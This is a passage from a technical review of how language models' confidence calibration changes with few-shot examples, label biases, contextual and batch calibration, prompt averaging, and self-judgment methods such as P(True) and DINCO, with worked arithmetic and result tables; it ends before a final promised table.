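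In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that models break the martingale property but argue that the violations do little harm. With 256 examples of a two-outcome process, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions differed from the correct probabilities by only about 0.04 on average. With few examples, the model was also much closer to the correct learner than to a rule that copies observed frequencies. That rule gives zero probability to any outcome that has not yet occurred, which is extreme overconfidence.

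Evidence on model size is mixed. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models update more consistently, while Gupta and colleagues found no clear benefit from size among the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

Reasoning makes a larger difference. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models the exact probabilities of various measurements for eight invented protein classes, then asked them to update the probability of each class using the results. Without reasoning, recent models often picked the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B and two other open models came close to the exact answer. This task is easier than few-shot classification in one respect, because the prompt states all the probabilities that a model would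 otherwise have to infer.

Even a model that updates almost correctly may need many examples to predict accurately. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits prediction error into two parts. The first is the uncertainty a correct learner would still have about the task, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. The second is the gap between the model and that learner. A correct learner's uncertainty does not harm calibration, so only the gap can explain miscalibration across tasks.

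### LLaMA models with up to eight examples

Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured calibration with zero to four examples and with eight. They tested LLaMA base models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, randomly drew examples for each test question from the training data, and repeated each experiment ten times. Confidence was the token probability of the answer. The table gives the ECE.

| Model and task | k = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
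|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, film review sentiment | 0.043 | 0.223 | 0.119 | 0.101 | 0.060 | 0.049 |
| LLaMA-30B, film review sentiment | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.139 | 0.126 | 0.112 | 0.080 |
| LLaMA-30B, news topics (AGNews) | 0.261 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.067 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| LLaMA-30B, CommonsenseQA | 0.048 | 0.232 | 0.290 | 0.253 | 0.283 | 0.289 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that calibration first gets worse and then better as the number of examples grows. The sentiment results fit this description, but the AGNews and CommonsenseQA results do not. On AGNews, the first example raised accuracy from 0.370 to 0.830 and mean confidence from 0.214 to 0.821, so the two rose together almost as they would for a correct learner. On CommonsenseQA, ECE rose sharply with the first example and stayed high.

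The low ECE without examples is no achievement, because it comes with low accuracy. LLaMA-7B had an ECE of only 0.038 on film reviews with no examples, but its accuracy was 0.483, slightly worse than tossing a coin. One example raised accuracy to 0.799 and ECE to 0.142. If the model gave every answer the same confidence, its Brier score would be A(1 − A) + ECE², where A is the accuracy:

No examples: 0.483 × 0.517 + 0.038² = 0.251

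One example: 0.799 × 0.201 + 0.142² = 0.181

The confidence became more useful by this measure, although its ECE almost quadrupled.

### Much of the error is underconfidence

As the first section showed, LLaMA-30B's high ECE on film reviews after one example mostly reflects underconfidence rather than overconfidence, because any ECE above the error rate must come from underconfidence. The same is true with more examples.

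| Examples | Error rate | ECE | Underconfidence, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.163 | 0.093 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.139 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.126 | 0.087 |
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.112 | 0.076 |
| 8 | 0.036 | 0.080 | 0.044 |

Underconfidence accounts for more than half of the ECE at every k in the table. An appendix to the study gives the ECE with one few-shot example as 0.339 instead of 0.163, without explaining the difference. The higher figure would imply even more underconfidence.

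CommitmentBank, a task where the model decides whether a passage supports a statement, provides more direct evidence. LLaMA-30B's accuracy rose from 0.696 with one example to 0.796 with eight, while its mean confidence rose only from 0.566 to 0.577. These confidences seem to be raw token probabilities, because the mean without examples was 0.193, and if the probabilities of the three labels added up to 1, the highest would be at least 0.333. Some of the apparent underconfidence may therefore be probability that the model gave to words that are not labels.

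Underconfidence alone could make ECE rise and then fall. Suppose the learner from the start of this section assumes that 40% of the labels in the prompt are wrong, when only 20% are. It still picks the rule with the most support, so the wrong assumption doesn't affect its accuracy, but its confidence rises too slowly. Its ECE is zero without examples, 0.20 with one, between 0.17 and 0.21 with two to four, and 0.12 with eight. ECE rises at first because the first example increases accuracy more than confidence, and it later falls as confidence catches up. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

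CommonsenseQA shows the opposite error, overconfidence. With four examples, LLaMA-30B gave nearly all its answers a confidence above 0.8, but only 64.4% were right. The examples for this task contained written reasoning, which the model imitated before it answered. The first example therefore both showed the model the task and introduced a chain of thought. Müller and colleagues found with later models that the token probability of an answer can be close to 1 after a chain of thought, whether or not the answer is right.

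### New information or a longer prompt?

Adding examples also lengthens the prompt, which could itself affect confidence. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues repeated a single example instead of adding new ones. In one version they repeated both the review and its label, and in another they repeated only the review and gave the label once. The table shows the results for LLaMA-7B on film reviews.

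| Prompt | Accuracy, k = 1 | Accuracy, k = 8 | ECE, k = 1 | ECE, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different examples | 0.740 | 0.954 | 0.098 | 0.064 |
| One example, repeated with its label | 0.740 | 0.820 | 0.098 | 0.111 |
| One example, only the review repeated | 0.740 | 0.607 | 0.098 | 0.219 |

The ECE fell only when the added examples were different, not copies. A correct learner would ignore copies because they add no information about the rule. A learner that mistook two copies for independent evidence would raise its confidence from 0.80 to 0.94 while its accuracy stayed at 0.80. LLaMA-7B still gained some accuracy from labelled copies, possibly because they made the answer format clearer.

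Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with much longer prompts in *Uncertainty Unveiled*. When they filled Llama-3.1-8B's prompt with copies of the same four or ten examples, the model's uncertainty did not fall as it did with new examples.

### Why one temperature did not correct the confidence

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct LLaMA-2-7B's confidence with temperature scaling, which had worked for Kadavath and colleagues' post-trained model. They compared it with scaling-binning, which fits a function from confidence to accuracy, sorts the function's outputs into ten equal-sized bins and replaces each output with its bin's average. The table shows the ECE when they fitted each method separately for each k.

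| Task | Examples | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Scaling-binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1 | 0.223 | 0.197 | 0.007 |
| Film reviews | 8 | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| CommitmentBank | 1 | 0.316 | 0.357 | 0.109 |
| CommitmentBank | 8 | 0.210 | 0.216 | 0.049 |
| AGNews | 1 | 0.057 | 0.074 | 0.009 |
| AGNews | 8 | 0.123 | 0.082 | 0.005 |

A single temperature can fail because it has to correct every confidence value at once. Suppose a model labels reviews with confidences of 0.51 and 0.60, and both groups are right 93% of the time. A temperature low enough to raise 0.51 to 0.93 would push 0.60 almost to 1. A more flexible function can raise both to 0.93. A single temperature can also fail with random examples if some prompts make the model overconfident and others make it underconfident, since the two need opposite corrections. Fitting a separate temperature to each prompt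 helped somewhat. On CommitmentBank with one-example prompts, for instance, it lowered the ECE from 0.316 to 0.217.

Giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the average accuracy, would also produce a very low ECE, so the very low ECE after scaling-binning is not evidence that the confidence scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones well.

### Why five examples helped on multiple-choice questions

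A year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues found that models were better calibrated with five examples than with none. They tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters on the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests.

The two results are compatible. Kadavath and colleagues listed the possible answers in the prompt and labelled them with letters, so the prompt specified the answer format even without examples. Their models were typically well calibrated in this zero-shot setting, and the researchers expected the single-token answers to help. Most of Zhang and colleagues' classification prompts gave much less guidance without examples, so the first example had to show both what the labels were and how to use them.

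The comparison between zero and five examples would also miss a rise in ECE at k = 1. The calibration curves in the 2022 study combine many tasks, so underconfidence on one task can cancel overconfidence on another. Correct updating implies calibration across a mixture of tasks, but this is weaker evidence of calibration on any single task.

Kadavath and colleagues drew their examples from the same set of questions as the test, and usually from the same task. Even when the number of examples stays the same, an unbalanced or badly ordered set can change the result by biasing the model toward one label.

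### When more examples do not improve discrimination

In the two-rule example, the second example helped the learner tell easy cases from hard ones. *Calibrate to Discriminate* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found little sign of this in Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models on five classification tasks, including topics, emotions and hate speech. With no examples and with ten, accuracy was about the same at high and low confidence, and in some cases low-confidence answers were right more often.

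ECE does not reveal this problem, so the researchers also used a measure called MacroCE:

½ × [(1 − mean confidence in right answers) + mean confidence in wrong answers]

MacroCE is 0.5 whenever right and wrong answers have the same mean confidence, whatever that confidence is. MacroCE falls towards 0 as the model's confidence rises on right answers and drops on wrong ones. Adding other reviews or headlines without labels, and asking the model to classify them together, improved both MacroCE and ECE. The improvement was larger when the researchers averaged the results over several sets of added texts. So the benefit of a longer prompt does not always come from the labels.

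Higher accuracy can also lower an overconfident model's ECE without any change in its confidence. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 post-trained models on open-ended questions with several kinds of prompt, including few-shot ones. Token probabilities had a lower ECE in settings where the models were more accurate.

### Current models

A post-trained model has already learned to follow instructions, so it needs examples less than a base model does. On AGNews, Zhang and colleagues found that the first example raised LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy from 0.573 to 0.832 and lowered its ECE from 0.102 to 0.037. The chat version already had an accuracy of 0.793 without examples, and its ECE went from 0.164 with no examples to 0.162 with one and 0.127 with eight.

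More recent evidence on post-training is mixed. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that instruction tuning worsens ECE on average, and that the chat template (the markup that separates the user's text from the model's) worsens it slightly further. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), instruction tuning raised ECE in five of eight pairs of models but lowered it in the other three, including Qwen2.5-7B, where it fell from 0.173 to 0.066.

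In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) found that accuracy typically rose as they added examples, but ECE improved only slightly on average. On one task, where the model decides whether to call a software tool, ECE got worse although accuracy was stable.

Dhar and colleagues also used the few-shot examples to calibrate the model's confidence. Because the prompt contains the correct labels, they could check the model's prediction for the second example after it had seen the first, its prediction for the third after it had seen two, and so on. They then fitted a temperature for that prompt to this small set of confidences and known outcomes. They also trained a small network, CalibFormer, to estimate the chance that the next answer is correct from the same data. The table shows the average ECE with randomly chosen examples, over eight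 tasks for the open models and four for Gemini.

| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature fitted to the prompt | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.091 | 0.072 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.209 | 0.076 | 0.055 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.049 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122 | 0.082 | 0.045 |

Both corrections improved with more examples, because each example adds another known outcome. The uncorrected confidence hardly improved with the same examples.

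Temperature scaling worked much better here than in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Fitting the temperature to each prompt probably helped. The direction of the error may also have helped, since Dhar and colleagues describe modern models as generally overconfident, and a single temperature above 1 can lower all of a model's high confidences together. Temperature scaling can still worsen calibration when there is little error to correct. On a product review task, it raised the ECE of Qwen3.5-9B from 0.049 to 0.070.

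### Dozens or hundreds of examples

Models with long context windows can take hundreds of examples in one prompt. In *Uncertainty Unveiled*, Wang and colleagues tested three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured the entropy of their answers, which is high when the probability is spread over several options. On easy tasks such as AGNews, the first few examples removed most of the uncertainty. On puzzles about the order of up to seven objects, the initial examples had little effect, and accuracy and confidence rose substantially only after several hundred.

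To find the source of the improvement, they gave the model six different sets of examples for the same question and split the total uncertainty into two parts. One part is the average uncertainty with a single set, and the other comes from disagreement between the sets. If the model gives the answer "yes" a probability of 0.9 with one set and 0.1 with another, each prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, but their average, 0.5, has an entropy of 1 bit. Disagreement between the sets accounts for the remaining 0.53 bits. In the experiments, total uncertainty fell mostly because the uncertainty within each set fell. On the hardest puzzles, disagreement between sets could grow as the prompts became longer, which partly offset this fall.

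These results are consistent with good calibration, but they do not establish it. Entropy measures how sure the model is, while calibration also depends on how often it is correct. If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.80 while confidence rises from 0.60 to 0.95, uncertainty falls as accuracy improves, but the model becomes overconfident by 0.15. AUROC stayed high and nearly constant for Llama-3.1-8B as the number of examples grew, but it would not detect this overconfidence either.

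More examples can also reduce accuracy, which would not happen on average to a correct learner. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B answered 76% of OpenBookQA science questions correctly with 256 examples but 73% with 512. If the model's confidence kept rising over that range, the extra examples would make its calibration worse.

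## How do the choice and order of few-shot examples bias confidence?

Two prompts with the same number of examples can produce very different predictions. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, an early large base model, one negative and one positive film review as examples. The model then classified new reviews with 88.5% accuracy. When they swapped the two examples, accuracy fell to 51.3%, about chance.

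### The biases in GPT-3

Zhao and colleagues traced this instability to three biases. The first favours labels that are frequent in the examples. With a single example, GPT-3 often repeated that example's label, which is why one example lowered accuracy on a 14-topic task from 36.0% to 25.9%. Similarly, when it was given factual questions with four solved examples in the prompt, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the example answers, although this was correct only 24.7% of the time.

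The second bias favours labels near the end of the prompt. When three positive reviews were followed by a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, so the last example outweighed the other three. On the factual questions, the model overused the answer from the first example by 8.5 percentage points and the answer from the fourth by 16.1.

The third bias favours words that are common in the training text. On the 14-topic task, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although both topics were equally common. Across the topics, how often the model chose a label correlated with how often the label's name appeared on the web, with a coefficient of 0.67.

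A preference for frequent labels can be correct. If a learner starts with no idea how common positive and negative reviews are, then sees three positive and one negative, it should put the chance that the next is positive at (3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 0.67. This preference hurt GPT-3 because the test set was balanced. Unlike label frequency, the order of randomly drawn examples carries no information, so a correct learner would ignore it.

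### How a label bias distorts confidence

Suppose a model's probabilities would be calibrated without the bias, and the bias multiplies the odds of "positive" by 7/3. The model then assigns "positive" a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.5 when a review gives no evidence either way.

| Calibrated probability of "positive" | Biased probability | Answer | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.37 | Negative | 0.63 | 0.80 |
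| 0.42 | 0.63 | Positive | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | Positive | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | Positive | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The model is overconfident when it answers "positive" and underconfident when it answers "negative". ECE can miss this, because it puts answers with the same confidence in the same bin regardless of their label. If half of the answers with a confidence of 0.63 are positive and half are negative, their combined accuracy is 0.61 and the bin looks almost perfectly calibrated. Computing ECE separately for each predicted label would reveal the error.

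GPT-3's errors often had this form. Zhao and colleagues found that, with one prompt, the model labelled too many reviews positive. When they required a probability of at least 0.68 for "positive", instead of 0.5, accuracy was 94%. The probabilities ranked the reviews well but were shifted towards "positive".

### Do newer models have the same biases?

Label bias persists in newer open models. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) tested 12 models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 families, with two examples in the prompt and equally common labels. The models leaned moderately towards "no" on yes-or-no questions. When deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they strongly favoured one of the three labels, and Llama-3.1-8B never used one of the other two. The bias was weaker on questions with four options, and generally weaker in larger and instruction-tuned models. On a set of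 reading questions, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the instruction-tuned version.

These tests show that the models favour some labels, but not whether the cause is the labels' frequency, position or wording. *SMMILE* (2025), a benchmark of medical questions with images, tests position directly. On 69 problems, it moves an example with the same answer as the test question to the beginning or end of the prompt, and it reports that models that handle both text and images still favour recent examples.

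### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration, which estimates the bias by giving the model an input with no content. It has three steps:

1. Keep the instructions and examples, but replace the test input with a string such as "N/A", and record the probability of each label.
2. Divide the label probabilities for the real input by these values.
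3. Rescale the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the model gives the empty input probabilities of 0.7 for "positive" and 0.3 for "negative", and gives a real review 0.6 and 0.4. Then

0.6 / 0.7 = 0.857 and 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.333,

and dividing each by their sum, 2.190, gives 0.39 and 0.61. The answer changes from positive to negative, because the review made "positive" less likely than it was with no review at all.

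"Calibrate Before Use" averaged the probabilities for three empty inputs. With four examples, this raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy at classifying news topics from 61.0% to 85.9%. Its standard deviation across different sets of examples fell from 10.9 points to 1.3.

Despite the method's name, Zhao and colleagues designed it to improve accuracy. They compare it to zeroing a weighing scale and note that this differs from matching confidence to accuracy. They needed only the label with the highest corrected score, so the way scores were converted to probabilities didn't affect their results, but it does affect confidence. Their general formula applies a softmax, which exponentiates the scores before rescaling them to sum to 1. With two labels and no bias to correct, rescaling alone leaves a probability of 0.99 unchanged, while the softmax lowers it to 0.88.

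### Why removing label bias is not enough

For two labels, a simple model separates label bias from general overconfidence. Let e be the log-odds of "positive" that the evidence justifies. The model's log-odds are then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a × e + b,

where b is the label bias and a is above 1 if the model exaggerates the evidence. The confidence is calibrated when a = 1 and b = 0. An empty input has e = 0, so it reveals b, and contextual calibration subtracts it. It leaves a unchanged. If a = 2, a justified probability of 0.70 becomes 0.845, and it is still 0.845 after the bias has gone. Temperature scaling has the opposite limitation. It divides the whole expression by T, which can correct a but only shrinks b.

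Subtracting b also assumes that the labels are equally common. If 70% of the reviews are positive, a probability of 0.7 for an empty input is correct, and contextual calibration would lower a calibrated 0.6 to 0.39.

### Batch calibration

An empty input can itself suggest an answer. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model deciding whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", they match, so the model tends to say yes. The researchers therefore estimate the bias by averaging the label probabilities over a batch of unlabelled test inputs. They then divide each label's probability by its average, using the same arithmetic as before. About ten inputs were enough for good results.

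With one example of each label in the prompt, the smallest PaLM 2 model had an average accuracy of 66.2% on 13 tasks. Contextual calibration lowered this to 62.4%, and batch calibration raised it to 74.4%. For the largest PaLM 2 model, contextual calibration raised accuracy from 75.2% to 77.8%, and batch calibration raised it to 81.1%.

Bhatt and Ivanova found a similar difference in Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives accuracy for the base model.

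| Questions | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, yes or no | 59.0% | 70.8% | 85.5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, three labels | 49.0% | 60.7% | 53.3% |
| Social science, four options | 69.7% | 55.7% | 69.7% |

The model had little bias on the four-option questions, and contextual calibration introduced some. The model's preference among the letters A to D on an empty question evidently did not predict its preference on real ones well. Bhatt and Ivanova also estimated corrections from 500 labelled questions and tried to reuse them. A correction kept at least 80% of its benefit in only 10% of transfers to another model or prompt and 22% of transfers to another dataset.

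Batch calibration also assumes that the labels are equally common. Suppose only 5% of the right answers are "yes", and the model is perfectly calibrated, with average probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. An input with a 10% chance of "yes" then gets

(0.10 / 0.05) / (0.10 / 0.05 + 0.90 / 0.95) = 0.68.

This probably explains why batch calibration failed on one task in *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). For each possible intention, the model must decide whether a customer's message expresses it, and the answer is usually no. Batch calibration lowered the F1 score, which combines the precision and completeness of the "yes" answers, from 40.1 to 12.3.

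### Does it improve calibration?

Li and colleagues also measured ECE before and after batch calibration. They put three examples in the prompt and used Flan-T5-large, an instruction-tuned model with 783 million parameters.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film ratings, five labels | 50.5% | 50.9% | 0.183 | 0.103 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, three labels | 52.2% | 61.3% | 0.351 | 0.043 |
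| Topics in party manifestos, eight labels | 19.3% | 31.0% | 0.476 | 0.072 |
| Hate speech, three labels | 40.2% | 45.1% | 0.271 | 0.117 |

ECE fell much more than accuracy rose, so average confidence must have fallen. This can happen when a model mostly answers with the label it is biased towards. For example, if the bias is 0.7 to 0.3, the correction lowers a confidence of 0.90 in that label to 0.79.

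Their results for two other tasks with two labels look wrong. On film review sentiment, they report an ECE of 0.915 with an accuracy of 95.2%. With two labels, the confidence is at least 0.5, so an ECE that high is impossible at this accuracy. Reversing the labels when computing ECE would produce about this value.

Dhar and colleagues found the opposite effect with a related method from 2024. The method hides each example in turn, predicts its label from the others and divides by the average of these predictions. On Phi-4-mini with random examples, this raised average ECE from 0.257 to 0.278 and worsened calibration on six of eight tasks. The largest increase, from 0.212 to 0.289, was on a task with 60 labels, where a few examples are not enough to estimate how strongly the model favours each label. Removing label bias can therefore improve calibration a good deal, but only if the estimate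 of the bias is accurate.

### Averaging over different prompts

Another approach is to ask the same question with several prompts and combine the predictions. The prompts can differ in their examples, the order of the examples or the wording of the task. Repeated sampling from one fixed prompt can't average out that prompt's bias, because every sample shares it.

Li and colleagues compared three ways to combine the predictions. Suppose three prompts give "positive" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40.

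| Method | How it works | Confidence in "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average each label's probability over all prompts | 0.75 |
| Maximum | Take each label's highest probability, here 0.95 and 0.60, and rescale | 0.61 |
| Majority | Average only the prompts that chose the winning label | 0.925 |

The majority method's confidence stays high because it discards the prompt whose answer differed from the majority. The next table gives the ECE of Flan-T5-large when both the examples and the wording varied.

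| Task | One prompt | Mean | Maximum | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film ratings | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.096 | 0.211 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.351 | 0.351 | 0.331 | 0.354 |
| Party manifestos | 0.476 | 0.354 | 0.193 | 0.480 |
| Hate speech | 0.271 | 0.237 | 0.160 | 0.278 |
| Average | 0.320 | 0.281 | 0.195 | 0.331 |

Changing only the examples made less difference, and the mean method lowered ECE by at most 0.011 on these tasks. The study reports that combining prompts reduces ECE by 43% on average, but this figure uses the best variant in each setting and includes fine-tuned models. When both examples and wording varied, the maximum method had a lower F1 score than a single prompt on the film ratings, the manifestos and hate speech.

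Averaging label probabilities across prompts gives a lower confidence than the average of the prompts' separate confidences, unless every prompt produces the same top label, in which case the two are equal. This is because each separate confidence is the probability of that prompt's own top label, while the combined confidence is the average probability of a single label. Accuracy usually stays about the same or rises.

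This helps an overconfident model but can overshoot. Suppose three prompts for a two-label task are each right 80% of the time.

| Confidence of each prompt | Errors | Mean confidence after averaging | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Always shared | 0.95 | 0.80 | +0.15 |
| 0.95 | Independent | 0.81 | 0.90 | −0.09 |
| 0.80 | Always shared | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | Independent | 0.70 | 0.90 | −0.19 |

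Averaging changes nothing if the prompts share all their errors. If their errors are independent, the average is underconfident even when each prompt is overconfident, and badly underconfident when each is calibrated. Real prompts for one model fall between these two cases. The maximum method is more likely to overcorrect into underconfidence, because each label's highest probability can rise but never fall as prompts are added. With enough varied prompts, confidence on a two-label task could approach 0.5 however accurate the model is.

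In practice, a model often remains overconfident after averaging. Dhar and colleagues averaged Phi-4-mini's predictions over five orders of the same examples. This lowered ECE on all eight tasks, but the mean fell only from 0.257 to 0.214. Order still affects this recent model, since averaging identical predictions would have changed nothing. When Cheng and colleagues averaged over sets of unlabelled texts, ECE fell sharply but F1 rose by only 0.01 to 0.07 across five Llama models, so the benefit was mostly better calibration.

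### One calibrator for many models and tasks

CalibFormer, the small network that Dhar and colleagues trained to estimate whether the next answer is correct, needs no labelled data beyond the examples in the prompt. At each example, it receives five numbers:

- the probabilities of the model's two most likely labels
- whether the model's previous prediction was right
- the probability that the model gave to the previous correct label
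- the squared error of that probability

None of these depends on the subject of the task or on the model's internal state, so the same network can work with new tasks and models. Dhar and colleagues trained it on the predictions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b on ten tasks. Because these three models were overconfident in similar ways, they also altered some of the probabilities and labels to imitate other patterns, including those of models that were already calibrated. They then tested the network on eight new tasks and four new models.

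The previous section gave the results for randomly chosen examples. When the researchers instead chose the examples most similar to each test input, the ECE changed as follows.

| Model | Random examples, uncorrected | Similar examples, uncorrected | Similar examples, temperature fitted to the prompt | Similar examples, CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257 | 0.183 | 0.084 | 0.061 |
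| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.209 | 0.180 | 0.070 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102 | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.049 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122 | 0.102 | 0.080 | 0.040 |

Examples similar to the input improved calibration even without a correction. For Phi-4-mini, the three largest gains were on the three tasks with the most labels (15, 47 and 60), where random examples are least likely to include the correct label. Similar examples also make label frequency informative, because texts that resemble the input often share its label. Dhar and colleagues warn that subtracting the apparent bias can then lower the model's confidence in the correct answer.

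Most of CalibFormer's advantage seems to come from training on many tasks rather than from its network design. Across the three open models, it lowered the average ECE from 0.181 for the uncorrected confidence to 0.054. A logistic regression on summaries of the same predictions lowered it to 0.057. Isotonic regression, which needs more data than one prompt provides, lowered it only to 0.111.

CalibFormer can slightly worsen the calibration of a model that is already well calibrated. With similar examples, it raised the ECE of Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions from 0.044 to 0.056. It also works only for classification and needs the probability of each label, although in a test on Phi-4-mini, estimating these probabilities from 20 samples was good enough.

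CalibFormer does not remove label bias. It changes the confidence but not the answer, so a review that the model wrongly labelled positive because of its examples stays positive. Its correction also doesn't depend on which label the model chose. In the two-label example above, among answers with a confidence of 0.63, 42% of the positive ones and 80% of the negative ones were right. If the prompts contained the same examples, CalibFormer would give both the same corrected confidence.

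## Do other samples or worked examples help a model judge its own answer?

After a model has answered a question, a second prompt can ask it how likely the answer is to be right. To help the model judge, the prompt can include other answers it sampled for the same question, or worked examples of judging, each with a question, a proposed answer and the correct verdict. Both kinds of help change only the model's confidence, not its answer.

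In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had language models judge their own sampled answers, using the same base models as in their multiple-choice tests. They sampled one response to a question at a temperature of 1. They then gave the model a second prompt that repeated the question, presented the response as a proposed answer and offered the options (A) true and (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigned to option (A).

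### Judging an answer on its own

The questions came from TriviaQA, GSM8K, simple arithmetic, Lambada (where the model fills in a missing word in a passage) and HumanEval (where it writes short programs). When the prompt contained only one proposed answer and no examples from the task, P(True) was usually close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Almost every arithmetic answer got a value above 0.5, whether right or wrong. The largest model still tended to give right answers higher values than wrong ones.

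The same model was well calibrated when it judged answer options written by people. Its own answers are probably harder to judge because a wrong answer it has just written is one it rates as plausible. In support of this, models of every size were better at separating right from wrong answers when a smaller model had written them.

### Adding five samples

The second version of the prompt lists five sampled answers between the question and the proposed answer. One example asks for the third president of the United States. The list has Thomas Jefferson three times (once as just "Jefferson"), George Washington once and James Monroe once, and the model must judge the proposed answer, "James Monroe".

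The list gives the model a rough version of the answer share, here 0.2 for Monroe. It also names rival answers, and the model may recognise one of them as correct. So the model can combine the count with its own knowledge, whereas a vote uses only the count.

The samples improved P(True) on all the short-answer tasks but helped less on GSM8K and HumanEval. Two correct worked solutions or programs can differ in every line, so a list of samples shows less clearly which answer the model favours.

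Part of the benefit may come from how the prompt presents the samples. Kadavath and colleagues call this version zero-shot because it has no examples from the task, but it starts with six fixed examples of judging. The proposed answer appears three times among the five samples in each of the three examples judged "true", and once in each of the three judged "false". The examples therefore teach the rule that frequent answers are right and rare ones are wrong. This rule usually works, but it would make the model confident in any mistake it repeats.

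### Adding 20 solved examples

The third version replaces the six fixed examples with 20 from the task itself and keeps the five samples. It had the best Brier score in every case. Kadavath and colleagues report that adding examples mainly improved calibration, with less effect on AUROC, so the examples changed the confidence values more than their ranking.

This comparison leaves out a fourth version, with 20 examples but no comparison samples, so it does not show how much the examples would help alone. On GSM8K and HumanEval, the six fixed examples seemed to work better than the 20 for picking out a more accurate set of answers (those with P(True) above 0.5). Small models also got good Brier scores on the hardest tasks simply because nearly all their answers were wrong, so a P(True) near zero for every answer scores well.

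### When confidences in rival answers add up to more than 1

Asking a model about one answer at a time can produce confidences that contradict each other. For example, if we ask it separately about three possible capitals of Australia, its confidences could add up to more than 100%.

| Answer | Confidence when asked separately | Normalised confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Sydney | 0.6 | 0.30 |
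| Melbourne | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The confidences add up to 2.0, but at most one of the answers can be right, so they cannot all be calibrated. Dividing each confidence by the total makes them add up to 1.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, built a method called DINCO on this idea. They suggest that a model that knows little about a subject becomes more confident in a claim just because the claim is in the prompt. Its confidence in one answer then says little until we know how readily it would accept the alternatives. The method has three steps:

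1. Have the model generate alternatives to its answer.
2. Ask for its confidence in the answer and in each alternative, in separate prompts.
3. Divide the confidence in the answer by the total, unless the total is below 1.

The exception in the third step covers lists that leave out the right answer. If the three confidences were 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the remaining 0.2 could belong to an answer that is not on the list, so the method leaves the confidences unchanged.

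Alternatives may also overlap. If the list contained "Canberra" and "Canberra, ACT" at 0.9 each and "Sydney" at 0.3, dividing by the total of 2.1 would reduce the confidence in Canberra to 0.43. The method therefore uses a small language model to check which answers contradict each other, and gives less weight to repeats. If it ignores the repeat completely, the total is 1.2 and the confidence is 0.75. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, the weights reduced the ECE of the normalised confidence from 0.358 to 0.171.

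Unlike a recalibration map, normalising can change how answers rank. If two answers each have a confidence of 0.9 but their totals are 1.0 and 2.0, their normalised confidences are 0.9 and 0.45. This improves discrimination if totals tend to be higher when the model is wrong, as Wang and Stengel-Eskin found for Qwen3-8B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. However, the total was also above 1 for many questions that the model got right, so the method lowers some confidences that were justified. It assumes that the prompt inflates the confidence in every alternative by the same factor. If a confidence of 0.9 in Canberra as the capital is justified and only the confidences in Sydney and Melbourne are too high, lowering Canberra to 0.45 makes it much too low.

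### How normalising compares with answer shares

The full method averages the normalised confidence with the answer share. The answer a model is most likely to write is often not the one it rates highest, so the two measures can rank different answers first. For Qwen3-8B, the two answers matched on only 592 of the 1,000 questions.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin allowed each method about ten responses or judgments per question, split into five samples and five alternatives for the combined method. The table shows the ECE on TriviaQA for the four open models and on SimpleQA for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

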